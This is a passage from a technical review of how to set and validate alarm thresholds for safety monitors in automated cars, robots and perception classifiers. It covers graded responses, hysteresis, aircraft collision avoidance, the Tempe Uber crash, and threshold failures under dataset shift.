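A certificate can be invalid even when the system stays safe. When the researchers added a disturbance to one system, the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, although none left the safe region. These alarms correctly signaled that the certificate was invalid, but an operator who cares only about whether the system leaves the safe region would consider them false.

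The last experiment used a simulated robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action policy, with episodes of 300 steps at 20 steps per second. The researchers set α to 10%, used the rising threshold, and stopped the arm at each alarm. None of the 30 normal episodes raised an alarm, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 9.5%. In 180 episodes with faults such as rotated commands or a force pushing the hand, the arm left its permitted workspace 83 times without the stop, 19 times with the rising threshold, 40 times with the constant one, and 65 times with the falling one. The monitor read the exact positions of the arm and objects from the simulator, so the results don't include the sensing errors a real robot would have.

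When an alarm preceded the exit, the median warning was 52 steps (2.6 seconds) with the rising threshold and 64 steps with the constant one, even though the constant threshold can never raise an alarm earlier than the rising one. This is probably because the constant threshold gave no warning of some fast exits, which its median therefore excludes. In some episodes, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, less than two seconds, before enough evidence could accumulate.

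The guarantee is also weak when expressed per hour, because episodes last only 15 seconds. An hour contains 240 episodes, so even the constant threshold's 10% cap would allow 24 false alarms an hour. Cao and colleagues suggest dividing the error budget among episodes. For one false alarm per 100 hours, α would have to be 1 in 24,000, which raises the threshold from 10 to 24,000. On a logarithmic scale, the higher threshold requires more than four times as much evidence, and the fastest exits already left too little time to reach 10.

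## Using several thresholds for graded responses

In most of the examples so far, an alarm triggered one fallback, so a single threshold had to serve for both weak and strong evidence. If that fallback is a hard stop, the threshold has to be high, and the vehicle doesn't respond to evidence that would have justified slowing down. Lowering the threshold makes the vehicle stop for hazards that probably don't exist. With several thresholds, a system can warn on weak evidence, slow down on stronger evidence and stop only on the strongest. Milder responses can also make alarms much less disruptive, as the recovery routine did in RESCUE.

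### A separate threshold for each response

Let f be the cost of a response in an ordinary case and b the harm it averts in a hazard. If the probability of a hazard is p, the response saves p × b − (1 − p) × f on average compared with doing nothing. The best response is the one that saves most. Moving from a milder response to a stronger one pays when

p / (1 − p) > (f_strong − f_mild) / (b_strong − b_mild)

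The mildest response is compared with doing nothing, for which f and b are both zero, so the formula reduces to the earlier rule for a single alarm.

Suppose an unanswered hazard does as much harm as 10,000 false warnings, and a car has four possible responses. The numbers below are invented, with harm measured in false warnings.

| Response | Cost in an ordinary case, f | Harm averted in a hazard, b |
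|---|---|---|
| Warn the driver | 1 | 2,000 |
| Slow down | 20 | 5,000 |
| Hand over control | 150 | 6,000 |
| Stop | 400 | 9,000 |

Warning is worthwhile once the odds of a hazard exceed 1/2,000, a probability of 0.05%. Slowing down costs 19 more than warning and averts 3,000 more units of harm, so it becomes better when the odds exceed 19/3,000, a probability of 0.63%. Stopping becomes better than slowing down when the odds exceed 380/4,000, a probability of 8.7%.

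Handing over is never the best choice. It costs less than stopping and averts more harm than slowing down, but it beats slowing down only above 11.5%, where stopping is better than either. At 8.7%, slowing down and stopping each save 416 units on average, while handing over saves 384.

Comparing each response only with doing nothing would give the wrong thresholds. Above 4.3%, stopping is better than doing nothing, but slowing down is better than stopping until 8.7%.

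The next table applies the three useful levels to the simulated monitor from earlier sections. On average, that monitor scores hazards three standard deviations higher than ordinary cases. One case in 10,000 is a hazard, and the counts are rounded.

| Level | Starts at a likelihood ratio of | Hazards per million cases | Ordinary cases per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response | – | 17 | 979,000 |
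| Warn | 5 | 29 | 18,900 |
| Slow down | 63 | 33 | 1,890 |
| Stop | 950 | 22 | 77 |

Together, the three levels save about 329,000 units per million cases. A monitor with only one response, set at its best threshold, would save 240,000 by slowing down, 185,000 by stopping or 146,000 by warning. The graded system saves 37% more than the best of these, using the same scores.

### Capping how often the monitor underrates a hazard

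A developer who can't justify one cost ratio will find it even harder to justify costs for several responses. In *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) rank the classes by severity and, instead of assigning costs, cap how often the classifier puts a case in a class that is too mild. For a car, the classes might be severe hazards that require a stop, moderate hazards that require slowing down, and ordinary cases. Each hazard class has its own cap α and its own tolerance δ, the acceptable probability of exceeding that cap.

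The method uses two scores. The first is the estimated probability that a case is severe, and the second is the estimated probability that it is moderate divided by the probability that it is ordinary. The algorithm chooses the two thresholds in sequence:

1. Hold out labeled severe and moderate cases that played no part in training the scores.
2. Use the first scores of the held-out severe cases to find the highest threshold that meets their cap. The calculation is the umbrella algorithm's, applied to hazards instead of ordinary cases.
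3. Set aside the moderate cases that score above this threshold. The system will treat them as severe, so it can't underrate them.
4. Use the second scores of the remaining moderate cases to find the highest second threshold that meets the moderate cap.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with lower values of the first threshold, and keep the pair that gives the fewest other errors on separate data.

Step 3 makes the second cap easier to meet. Suppose 100 of 200 held-out moderate cases remain after step 3, and α and δ are both 5%. Only about half of moderate cases can still be underrated, so the miss rate within that half can be higher than 5%. The algorithm adds a safety margin of 2/√200, or about 0.14, to the observed 0.5 and allows a miss rate of 0.05/0.64, or 7.8%. The second threshold can be set at the fourth-lowest score among the 100. If the two scores are unrelated, that is about the eighth-lowest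 among all 200. A calculation that ignored the first threshold would have to use the fifth-lowest. The higher threshold means fewer ordinary cases trigger a slowdown.

In a simulation with 500 cases per class, this refinement cut the share of ordinary cases rated moderate from 8.2% to 4.6%. Wang and colleagues also confirmed that setting thresholds so the observed error rate matches a 5% cap does not reliably keep the true rate below it. With that approach, the true rate of underrating severe cases exceeded 7.4% in one of every 20 simulated datasets. With their own method, the level exceeded equally often was 4.5%.

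Yang, Shen and colleagues (*HNPclassifier*, June 2026) published software for the method and tested it on a problem with a rare top class. They used 253,680 responses to a US health survey, in which 1.8% of people had pre-diabetes, 13.9% had diabetes and the rest had neither. They ranked pre-diabetes highest because treatment can still prevent the disease at that stage. They set loose caps of 40% for pre-diabetes and 20% for diabetes, each with a tolerance of 20%. The table shows the average results for logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, over 100 random splits of the data.

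| | Ordinary classifier | With hierarchical caps |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-diabetes rated too low | 100% | 35.7% |
| Diabetes rated too low | 82.2% | 15.5% |
| All cases classified wrongly | 15.4% | 44.8% |

The ordinary classifier had a low overall error because it ignored the rare class. With the caps, the classifier exceeded the limit for pre-diabetes in 13% of splits, which was within the tolerance. But the reported rates imply that it put 36% to 50% of healthy people in one of the two disease classes, an error the method does not cap. A perception monitor with equally weak scores would trigger braking constantly, so a developer should check the false-alarm rate at each level before accepting a set of caps.

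### Adding a threshold for abstaining

Kumar, Darabi and colleagues (2025) use two thresholds for different purposes in *Beyond Confidence*. Their method works on classifiers, which give a probability to each possible label. A label's score is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely labels score high.

The researchers set the conformal threshold by scoring the correct label of each calibration example and applying the conformal rank rule with α = 10%. For a new image, the system keeps as plausible every label that scores at or below this threshold. If the new image is exchangeable with the calibration examples, this set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time on average. The abstention threshold, which determines when the system should give no answer, is the value that maximizes the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate on the calibration data. A detection here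 means abstaining when the system should.

Together, the thresholds could let a vehicle continue normally when one label is plausible, slow down when several are, and use a stronger fallback when the classifier abstains. Kumar and colleagues didn't test vehicle responses. They added simulated rain, fog, snow and motion blur to photographs from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and to 3D object shapes from ModelNet40, which stood in for LiDAR data.

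The abstention score separated good from bad cases well on ImageNet (AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.995) and less well on CIFAR-100 (0.77 to 0.93). As motion blur on CIFAR-100 got worse, abstentions rose from 27% to 58%. Coverage, the share of label sets containing the correct answer, fell from 92.3% to 77.2%, although the paper's abstract reports that it stayed above 90%. The coverage guarantee no longer applied because blurred images aren't exchangeable with clear ones. The abstract also reports that abstention rose from 13.5% to 63.4%, but the first figure is from ModelNet40 and the second from ImageNet. On ImageNet, the system abstained on about half of the images even under mild conditions, which is far too often for a car that stops or hands over control each time.

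The rule for choosing the abstention threshold also suits rare hazards poorly. Maximizing the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate puts the threshold where the likelihood ratio is 1. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, that amounts to treating a miss as 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm, whatever response the alarm triggers. Only about 1 in 700 of the simulated monitor's alarms would then be real. A developer could keep the conformal threshold and set the abstention threshold by the relative harm of misses and false alarms, or by a cap on false alarms.

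### Preventing flicker between levels

A score close to a threshold can cross it many times in a few seconds. Suppose a car slows down whenever its monitor's score is above 0.60. The monitor runs at 10 frames per second, and its scores average 0.60, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 0.05. Each frame's score is equally likely to be above or below the threshold, so the car would start and end a slowdown about 2.5 times a second.

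Hysteresis prevents this by using a lower threshold to clear an alarm than to raise it. If the slowdown starts above 0.60 but ends only below 0.45, noise has to push the score down by three standard deviations to end it too early. That happens about once in 740 frames, or every 74 seconds. Each level needs its own pair of thresholds. A car might stop when the score rises above 0.90 and return to driving slowly only when it falls below 0.75.

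Hysteresis doesn't affect when the first alarm in an episode begins, so a cap on the share of episodes with a false alarm still holds. But each false alarm lasts longer, which can be dangerous if it leaves the car standing in a traffic lane. The right gap between the thresholds for starting and ending an alarm depends on the response. A warning light can stay on for a few extra seconds with little harm, but ending a stop sooner may require additional evidence, such as data from a second sensor.

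Aircraft collision-avoidance systems had the same problem. Crews on parallel approaches sometimes received several advisories about the same nearby aircraft, because the two aircraft were closing so slowly that the advisory kept ending and starting again. A later software version made the conditions for ending an advisory stricter.

### Warnings before action in aircraft and cars

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners has used two main alert levels for decades. It estimates the time until another aircraft reaches its closest point by dividing the distance between the two by their closing speed. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration, a traffic advisory comes 20 to 48 seconds before that point. It helps the crew look for the other aircraft and prepare, but they must not maneuver in response. A resolution advisory comes 15 to 35 seconds before the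 closest point and gives them instructions for climbing or descending.

The thresholds vary with altitude, because longer warning times give more protection but also cause more unnecessary alerts. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, the two advisories come at 40 and 25 seconds. Within about 1,000 feet of the ground, where there is little room to maneuver, TCAS gives only traffic advisories. It also grades its instructions. It first gives the least disruptive one that will keep the aircraft far enough apart, then strengthens it if necessary.

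TCAS is only a partial model for perception monitors. Other aircraft report their altitude by radio, so its inputs are much more reliable than a neural network's classification of a dark shape on the road. TCAS also has more time, since its designers assume that pilots will begin to respond within five seconds, which would be far too slow for most emergencies in a car.

In cars, the warning and the braking come much closer together. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a Volvo system that warns the driver and then brakes if the driver does nothing. Volvo simulated how the system would have responded to a pedestrian crossing the road in front of a car traveling at about 44 mph. It would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds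 before. Even when the driver didn't react, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors. The 1.1 seconds between warning and braking may be too short for a distracted driver to react in, so the automatic braking provides most of the protection.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) proposes graded responses within the perception system. If one of several neural networks disagrees with the majority about the objects near the car, the system ignores that network. If the scene contains something unlike the training data, the system switches to a simpler method that finds objects from the shapes in a LiDAR scan. As a last resort, it brings the car to a safe stop.

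The researchers tested only the emergency stop, in a parking lot, and reported no error rates. In one test, a camera network classified a car poster on a box as a truck, the LiDAR network didn't recognize a vehicle, and the test car stopped. With only two networks, a disagreement can't show which one to ignore, so the first level would need at least three networks.

### The Tempe crash

The pedestrian in Volvo's simulation was based on a real crash. On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car with an automated driving system developed by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software delayed emergency braking to limit false alarms. It was part of the driving system rather than a separate perception monitor, but its designers faced the same choice. The NTSB reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data:

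| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | Her classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". |
| 1.5 s | The system places her partly in the car's path and plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 s | Steering around her is no longer possible. The system recognizes an emergency and suppresses braking for one second. |
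| 0.2 s | The suppression ends. The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 s | The human operator takes the steering wheel. |
| 0 s | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph. |

Each new classification made the software discard the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. The system defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The one-second delay gave the system time to check whether the hazard was real and gave the operator time to take over, but the system didn't alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not if it would only make the crash less severe.

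Uber had reason to worry about unnecessary braking. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, although rear-end crashes can have other causes. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action can be reasonable in a system still under development, but it concluded that Uber's braking design made testing on public roads riskier, especially because Uber had also switched off Volvo's warning and braking system. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, with Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

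Removing the delay alone might not have helped much. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, immediate braking at 7 m/s², starting 1.2 seconds before impact, would have cut the impact speed from 39 to about 17 mph. But the system limited how quickly braking could increase, so it would have needed more than 1.2 seconds to brake that hard, and the impact speed would have been about 30 to 35 mph.

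A milder response could have started 3.8 seconds before impact, while the system was still alternating between classifications. Braking gently then, at 2 m/s², would have delayed the car's arrival at the crash site by about 0.9 seconds and slowed it to about 24 mph, and the pedestrian might have walked clear. This doesn't prove that unstable classifications are a good trigger, because nobody has reported how often they would have slowed the car unnecessarily. But a false alarm that causes gentle braking does much less harm than one that causes an emergency stop, so the threshold for gentle braking could have been lower.

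After the crash, Uber phased out the delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision. It also changed the frequency of its own radars so that Volvo's warning and braking system could stay active.

### How people respond to false and graded alarms

The operator in Tempe was supposed to be the main protection in an emergency. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a video. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and noted that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. Handing control to a human is therefore least dependable when hazards are rare.

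Frequent false alarms also lead people to stop acting on alarms. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of participants answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were real. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) compared automated aids prone to false alarms with aids prone to misses. False alarms hurt overall performance more than misses did, and they made participants less willing to act on an alarm or to trust the aid when it was silent.

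These findings undermine the warning level in the four-response example. It applies only when the probability of a hazard is below 0.63%, so more than 99% of its warnings are false. If drivers responded only as often as warnings were real, they would ignore almost all of them. The example assumes that a warning averts 2,000 units of harm, but if it averts 250 or less, it is never the best response. The alarms in the experiments were far more reliable, so the exact response rate is a guess, but a developer shouldn't assume that a warning that does little harm when false will remain effective however often it is wrong.

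Showing how likely an alarm is to be real can help. *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, 1988) reports an experiment in which people did a tracking task and a monitoring task, with alarms that used colors or spoken words to show how likely a signal was. The displays helped participants divide their attention without necessarily adding to their workload. *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared such alarms with simple on-off alarms. Participants trusted the graded alarms more, complied with them more often and performed better on both of their tasks.

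More detailed alarms don't always help. In the driving experiment by Cummings and colleagues described earlier, distinct sounds for different types of collision worked no better than a single master alarm. Those sounds identified the type of hazard rather than its likelihood, so the result doesn't contradict the other two studies. All of these experiments took place in laboratories or simulators, where alarms were much more common than they would be in a car that encounters a hazard once every few months.

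Graded instructions confused some pilots using TCAS, an aircraft collision avoidance system. Pilots had ignored most of the initial advisories that told them to reverse a climb or descent, so designers changed the system to tell many of them to limit their vertical speed first, which seemed easier to follow. The limits came in several strengths, and the spoken instruction was "adjust vertical speed". Some pilots adjusted it in the wrong direction and moved closer to the other aircraft. A later version replaced those limits with a single instruction to level off. Flight Safety Foundation quotes guidance that a delayed or reluctant response can reduce or cancel TCAS's protection.

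### More thresholds with the same few hazards

Every additional level requires another threshold, and developers may have too few hazards to validate even one. How serious this is depends on how they set the levels.

Hierarchical caps require more hazard examples because they divide the hazards by severity. In the method of Wang and colleagues, the umbrella algorithm's minimum of 59 examples applies to each capped class, so three hazard classes need 177. Sixty hazards in a single class would support a cap as low as 4.9%, but divided equally among three classes, they would support caps no lower than 13.9%. Because each cap can fail separately, keeping the chance that any of the three fails below 5% requires a stricter δ for each, which raises the minimum to 80 examples per class.

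Thresholds on a single score are easier to validate because every hazard provides evidence about all of them. With 60 hazards, the 95% margin of error for one detection rate near 50% is about 13 percentage points. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a margin of 18 points that holds for every threshold at once. Adding a third or fourth level therefore requires no more hazards, although 18 points is already a wide margin.

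The strongest response can need many more ordinary cases to check its false-alarm rate than the milder ones do. In the four-response example, the false-alarm rate is 2.1% for a warning or anything stronger, but only 0.0077% for a stop. Confirming these rates with 95% confidence takes at least 143 independent ordinary cases for the 2.1% rate and about 39,000 for the stop rate. A developer with limited data could therefore deploy the milder responses first and leave the stop to a separate, simpler system that already has a safety record.

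The other objection is that a mild response may use up the time needed for a strong one. A car traveling at 30 m/s that immediately brakes at 8 m/s² stops after 56 meters. If it only warns for the first second before braking that hard, it needs 86 meters. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s² during that second, it needs 78 meters.

A system shouldn't have to pass through every level. Under the expected-cost rule, the response depends only on the current probability of a hazard, so a sudden strong signal can trigger a stop without a warning first. The harm that each response can prevent should also depend on the time left, as it does in TCAS. When a collision is one second away, a warning prevents almost no harm, so the system should consider only braking.

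## Why a threshold tuned on one dataset fails on another

Every method described so far sets its threshold on recorded cases and assumes that new cases will resemble them. That assumption fails when a car moves to another city, a supplier replaces a camera or the weather changes, and the same threshold can then give very different false-alarm and miss rates. A threshold can also fail even when conditions stay the same, if the developer set it on too few cases or tried too many candidate thresholds on the same data.

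| Cause | What changes | What stops holding |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases score higher or lower | False-alarm rate | Caps on false alarms |
| Hazards look different | Miss rate | Caps on misses |
| Prevalence changes | Precision, with both error rates unchanged | Thresholds chosen by expected cost, precision or F1 |
| A few extreme cases determine the threshold | The capped rate, up or down | The cap for that one threshold, though an average guarantee still holds |
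| The developer kept the best of many thresholds | True rates are worse than the measured ones | Guarantees for a threshold fixed by a rule in advance |

A threshold that caps the false alarm rate is set using only ordinary cases, so the cap still holds if the hazards change. A cap on the miss rate likewise still holds if the ordinary cases change. New kinds of hazard are harder to notice than changes in the ordinary cases, because operators see extra false alarms but may never learn of a miss.

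Ordinary scores can shift when the mix of conditions changes, even if the scores within each condition stay the same. In the earlier example of a monitor that is usable in dry weather but not in rain, the overall false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to 13% if rain fell on 30% of drives instead of 10%.

Prevalence can differ widely between datasets. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, tested monitors on four collections of surveillance video, where the share of abnormal test frames ranged from 6% to 82%. A monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would have a precision of 98% at 82% prevalence and 36% at 6% prevalence.

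As with the driving frames discussed earlier, a large calibration set can contain few independent cases. *What Frame-Level Labels Can and Cannot Do for Small-UAV Point Detection* (2026) describes a detector that looks for small drones in thermal video. Its threshold was set using 1,153 drone-free frames from only 15 video sequences. In new drone-free frames from the same dataset, the detector's response exceeded the threshold in 634 of 1,920 (33%). The study measures false alarms in peaks per frame, so the 33% isn't directly comparable with its false-alarm target.

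Keeping the best of many candidates also makes its measured error rate look too low. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a monitor, each with a true false-alarm rate of 5%, on 200 ordinary cases. If the results are independent, the best version will typically show a rate of about 2.5%. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, avoid this bias with a procedure called Learn then Test. They list the candidate thresholds in advance, test them from lowest to highest, and stop at the first failure. The procedure can select an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test, so the chance of selecting one is no higher than the error probability of a single test.

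### How a small shift multiplies false alarms

In the simulated monitor from earlier sections, ordinary cases score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and hazards score 3 on average. The table shows the false-alarm rates when the developer sets the threshold correctly and a new camera then raises all ordinary scores slightly.

| Target | Threshold | After a shift of 0.5 | After a shift of 1 |
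|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645 | 12.6% (2.5 times the target) | 26% (5 times) |
| 1% | 2.326 | 3.4% (3.4 times) | 9.2% (9 times) |
| 0.1% | 3.090 | 0.48% (4.8 times) | 1.8% (18 times) |
| 0.01% | 3.719 | 0.064% (6.4 times) | 0.33% (33 times) |

When the scores shift upward, the false alarm rate rises by a larger factor if its target was lower. If a bell curve moves up by d, its height at score t is multiplied by exp(d × t − d²/2), which grows with t. For a shift of 0.5, this factor is 2.0 at the threshold for a 5% target and 5.7 at the threshold for a 0.01% target. Developers have to use low targets when hazards are rare. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the same shift would cut the precision of the monitor with the 0.01% target from 19% to 3.5%.

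Shifts of this size occur in practice. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) presents a monitor that uses a ship's radio signal to check its claimed identity. At least ten days later, a threshold chosen for a 5% false alarm rate produced a rate of 20.9%, although the scores still ranked the cases as well as before. If the scores followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.84 standard deviations would be enough to explain the increase.

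*DOCTOR TRIGGER* (Lee, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a full table of results for thresholds moved between datasets. The software it describes checks whether a face image circulating online still matches the version its publisher released, so a false alarm is the rejection of a genuine image. The results do not cover physical hazards. The researchers used the same trained network throughout, set its threshold on each of three datasets to reject 0.1% of genuine images, and applied each threshold to the other two.

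| Threshold set on | Rejected in FF++ | Rejected in Celeb-DF | Rejected in DFDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FF++ | 0.11% | 0% | 6.4% |
| Celeb-DF | 3.9% | 0.16% | 13% |
| DFDC | 0% | 0% | 0.10% |

Moving a threshold from one dataset to another produced rejection rates from zero to about 125 times the target. With a 1% target, the threshold from Celeb-DF rejected 15% of DFDC images. Tightening the target to 0.1% reduced these false alarms only to 13%. No single shift of a bell curve fits both figures, so a group of DFDC images probably scored far outside the range seen in Celeb-DF.

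Small samples also contributed. Celeb-DF supplied only 209 genuine faces, each scored by three trained copies of the network, and only one of the 627 scores was beyond the 0.1% threshold. The zeros for Celeb-DF are consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.4%. The software also embedded a weaker identifying signal in the DFDC images, so the table can't separate the effect of the dataset from that of the signal. The table also doesn't show how many manipulated images each threshold would have caught.

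### Twenty-four monitors and nine threats

Dang and colleagues ran the main direct study of how the choice of tuning data affects a monitor's threshold. They counted an image as a hazard if a classifier labeled it wrongly. They used three collections of images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN), two neural networks for each collection, and four kinds of monitor for each network, for a total of 24 monitors. Two kinds calculated the score from the classifier's outputs, and two compared its internal features with those of the training images.

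Each monitor faced nine threats, one at a time. Three were sets of images showing things the classifier had never learned to recognize. Another three were distortions: brightening, pixelation and blur. The rest were adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to make the classifier err. For each threat, the researchers tuned the threshold on four different sets:

- familiar images only, some of which the classifier also got wrong
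- familiar images plus examples of the actual threat
- familiar images plus the eight other threats
- familiar images plus all nine threats

They always tested the threshold on separate familiar images mixed with separate examples of the actual threat.

They first chose the threshold with the highest F1, which caused the monitor to reject every test image in the 116 of 864 runs mentioned earlier. This can happen when most of the tuning images are errors. If 80% are errors, a monitor that always alarms has an F1 of 0.89, which a more selective threshold may not beat.

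The researchers tried two remedies. The first repeated examples from the smaller class until errors made up 40% to 60% of the tuning set, then maximized F1. The second maximized the geometric mean √(D × (1 − F)), where D is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate. This measure does not depend on how common errors are. Maximizing F1 on the rebalanced set generally caught more errors, and maximizing the geometric mean gave fewer false alarms.

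With both rules, tuning on familiar images plus the actual threat worked best. Adding the eight other threats did not make up for leaving it out. When those eight were already in the tuning set, adding the actual threat made no statistically significant difference, because its examples were too small a share of the set to affect the threshold much. Dang and colleagues recommend that developers who don't know the threat tune on familiar images alone, using the geometric mean.

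One example shows how far the threshold can move. The monitor measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images, and the threat is an adversarial attack. The AUROC is 0.848 in every row because only the threshold changes.

| Tuning set | Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | Rebalanced F1 | 97.1% | 45.1% |
| Plus the actual threat | Rebalanced F1 | 90.9% | 31.9% |
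| Plus the other threats | Rebalanced F1 | 93.7% | 35.1% |
| Familiar images | Geometric mean | 90.9% | 31.9% |
| Plus the actual threat | Geometric mean | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Plus the other threats | Geometric mean | 61.3% | 15.7% |

In the last row, the monitor misses 38.7% of errors, compared with 12.1% when the threshold is tuned on the actual threat. The mixed threats included images that looked very unusual but were classified correctly, and their high scores pushed the threshold up. The researchers picked this example because the tuning sets gave unusually different results, so it isn't typical.

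The study has clear limits for road vehicles. Its images are only 32 pixels wide, and its networks classify whole images rather than locating objects. Errors were common in the tests, and neither of the two improved rules accounts for how rare hazards are or the consequences of each mistake. The statistical tests compare the tuning sets' rankings across 216 cases, so they show which sets did better but not by how much. Building the best tuning set requires knowing the threat in advance, and the researchers point out that a developer with examples of the threat would normally train the classifier on them.

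### Moving LiDAR thresholds between conditions

Patel and Jung carried out the closest later study on driving data. They combined four neural networks that detect cars in LiDAR scans. In their study, a hazard is a detected box that doesn't match a labeled car closely enough. An alarm rejects the detection, so the path-planning software never receives it, and a false alarm discards a correctly detected car. They used two scores, one that rises when the networks disagree about a car's position and size, and another that rises when the networks have little confidence that a car is there.

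The researchers capped the share of wrong detections among those the monitor accepts. For all detections pooled together, that share is

π(1 − D) / [π(1 − D) + (1 − π)(1 − F)]

where π is the share of all detections that are wrong. It depends on the miss rate, the false-alarm rate and the prevalence, so a change in any of them can break the cap. The researchers averaged the share over frames, which makes it also depend on how the wrong detections are spread.

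Thresholds set on near objects and used unchanged on far ones often failed to meet the 10% cap, as did thresholds set in clear weather and used unchanged in rain. Thresholds moved in the opposite direction met it. The table lists the changes that led to four of the failures.

| Threshold moved | AUROC | Share of detections that are wrong | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI dataset | 0.915 to 0.845 | 34% to 76% | – |
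| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 to 0.655 | 19% to 51% | – |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 to 0.856 | 33% to 42% | Wrong detections spread differently over frames |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 to 0.905 | 35% to 55% | Median score of correct detections fell from 0.23 to 0.12 |

In rain, the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates barely changed, but the pooled share of wrong detections rose from 12% to 17%. The formula gives almost exactly that increase from the change in prevalence alone. Scores were lower overall on KITTI than on nuScenes, so the nuScenes threshold accepted about 25% of the wrong detections on KITTI, compared with 8% on nuScenes.

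Only one transfer exceeded the stricter 1% cap on all five random splits of the data. It moved the threshold from nuScenes to KITTI and used the score based on disagreement about position and size. But thresholds that met the 1% cap after a transfer kept at most 29% of the correct detections, so at least 71% of them triggered false alarms.

All these results were calculated as if frames were independent, which they are not. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead of frames, only 5 of 240 tests were conclusive, and none showed that a moved threshold had exceeded its cap. The rain results come from only 24 scenes, which also differed from the clear ones in location and traffic. Moving between datasets also meant switching to a different trained detector. The study's explanation of how LiDAR thresholds can fail is therefore more convincing than its evidence of how often they fail.

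### Why a good AUROC does not rescue an old threshold

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a new camera adds 1 to every score, the simulated monitor's AUROC stays at 0.98, but a threshold set for 0.1% false alarms now gives 1.8%. With real data, AUROC rose from 0.749 on nuScenes to 0.905 on KITTI, but the threshold set on nuScenes let through three times the share of wrong detections on KITTI.

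A score can also have a high AUROC but perform poorly at the false-alarm rate a system needs. Lee and colleagues compressed their images as a video service might, then set a new threshold for them, intended to reject 1% of genuine images. One score had an AUROC of 0.973 but detected only 3.6% of the swapped faces at that threshold. Its AUROC was high because it would have detected many more at higher false-alarm rates.

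In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) found a similar gap in a simulated robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action policy. Their monitor reads the policy's internal activations. On failed episodes in which a black rectangle covered part of the camera image, it identified the steps just before failure with an AUROC of 0.972. But with a threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from undisturbed episodes, it raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per undisturbed episode. A few of these warnings may have been justified, because the policy fails some tasks even with a clear view.

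### Why re-tuning cannot repair a bad score

Changing the threshold only moves a monitor along the same operating curve, so it can't help if the score no longer ranks hazards above ordinary cases. In Rashidi's tests, each monitor scored video frames by how much they differed from the normal frames in its training data. The average AUROC was 0.704 on the scenes a monitor was trained on and 0.499 on other datasets, no better than guessing. To catch 90% of abnormal frames in a new scene, a monitor had to alarm on about 90% of the normal ones too. On one dataset, the average AUROC was 0.424, so normal frames tended to score higher than abnormal ones.

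In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026) trained networks to recognize glaucoma, an eye disease, in medical images from one dataset and tested them on others. The average AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.702 on the other datasets. At the original thresholds, the false-alarm rate rose from 13% to 49% and the miss rate from 17% to 27%.

The researchers then reset each threshold using 10% of the new images (48 to 70 per dataset). False alarms fell to 33%, but misses rose to 39%, and balanced accuracy improved only from 0.616 to 0.639. More images would hardly have helped, because an AUROC of 0.702 allows a balanced accuracy of at most about 0.65 if the scores for the two classes follow bell curves of equal width.

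Changing the score helped more. Adjusting the colors of all images to match a reference raised the AUROC on new datasets to 0.755, and training with stronger random color changes raised it to 0.754. Training on two datasets together did not improve it. On a fourth dataset, the AUROC stayed near 0.5 whatever the researchers tried.

A developer also cannot assume that the best score for one system will be best for the next. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) found that the leading scores changed with the type of network and with how far the new images were from the training data. They compared only rankings, not thresholds. A developer who moves a monitor to new data should therefore check its operating curve on that data before tuning the threshold.

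### Calibrating on data from the target setting

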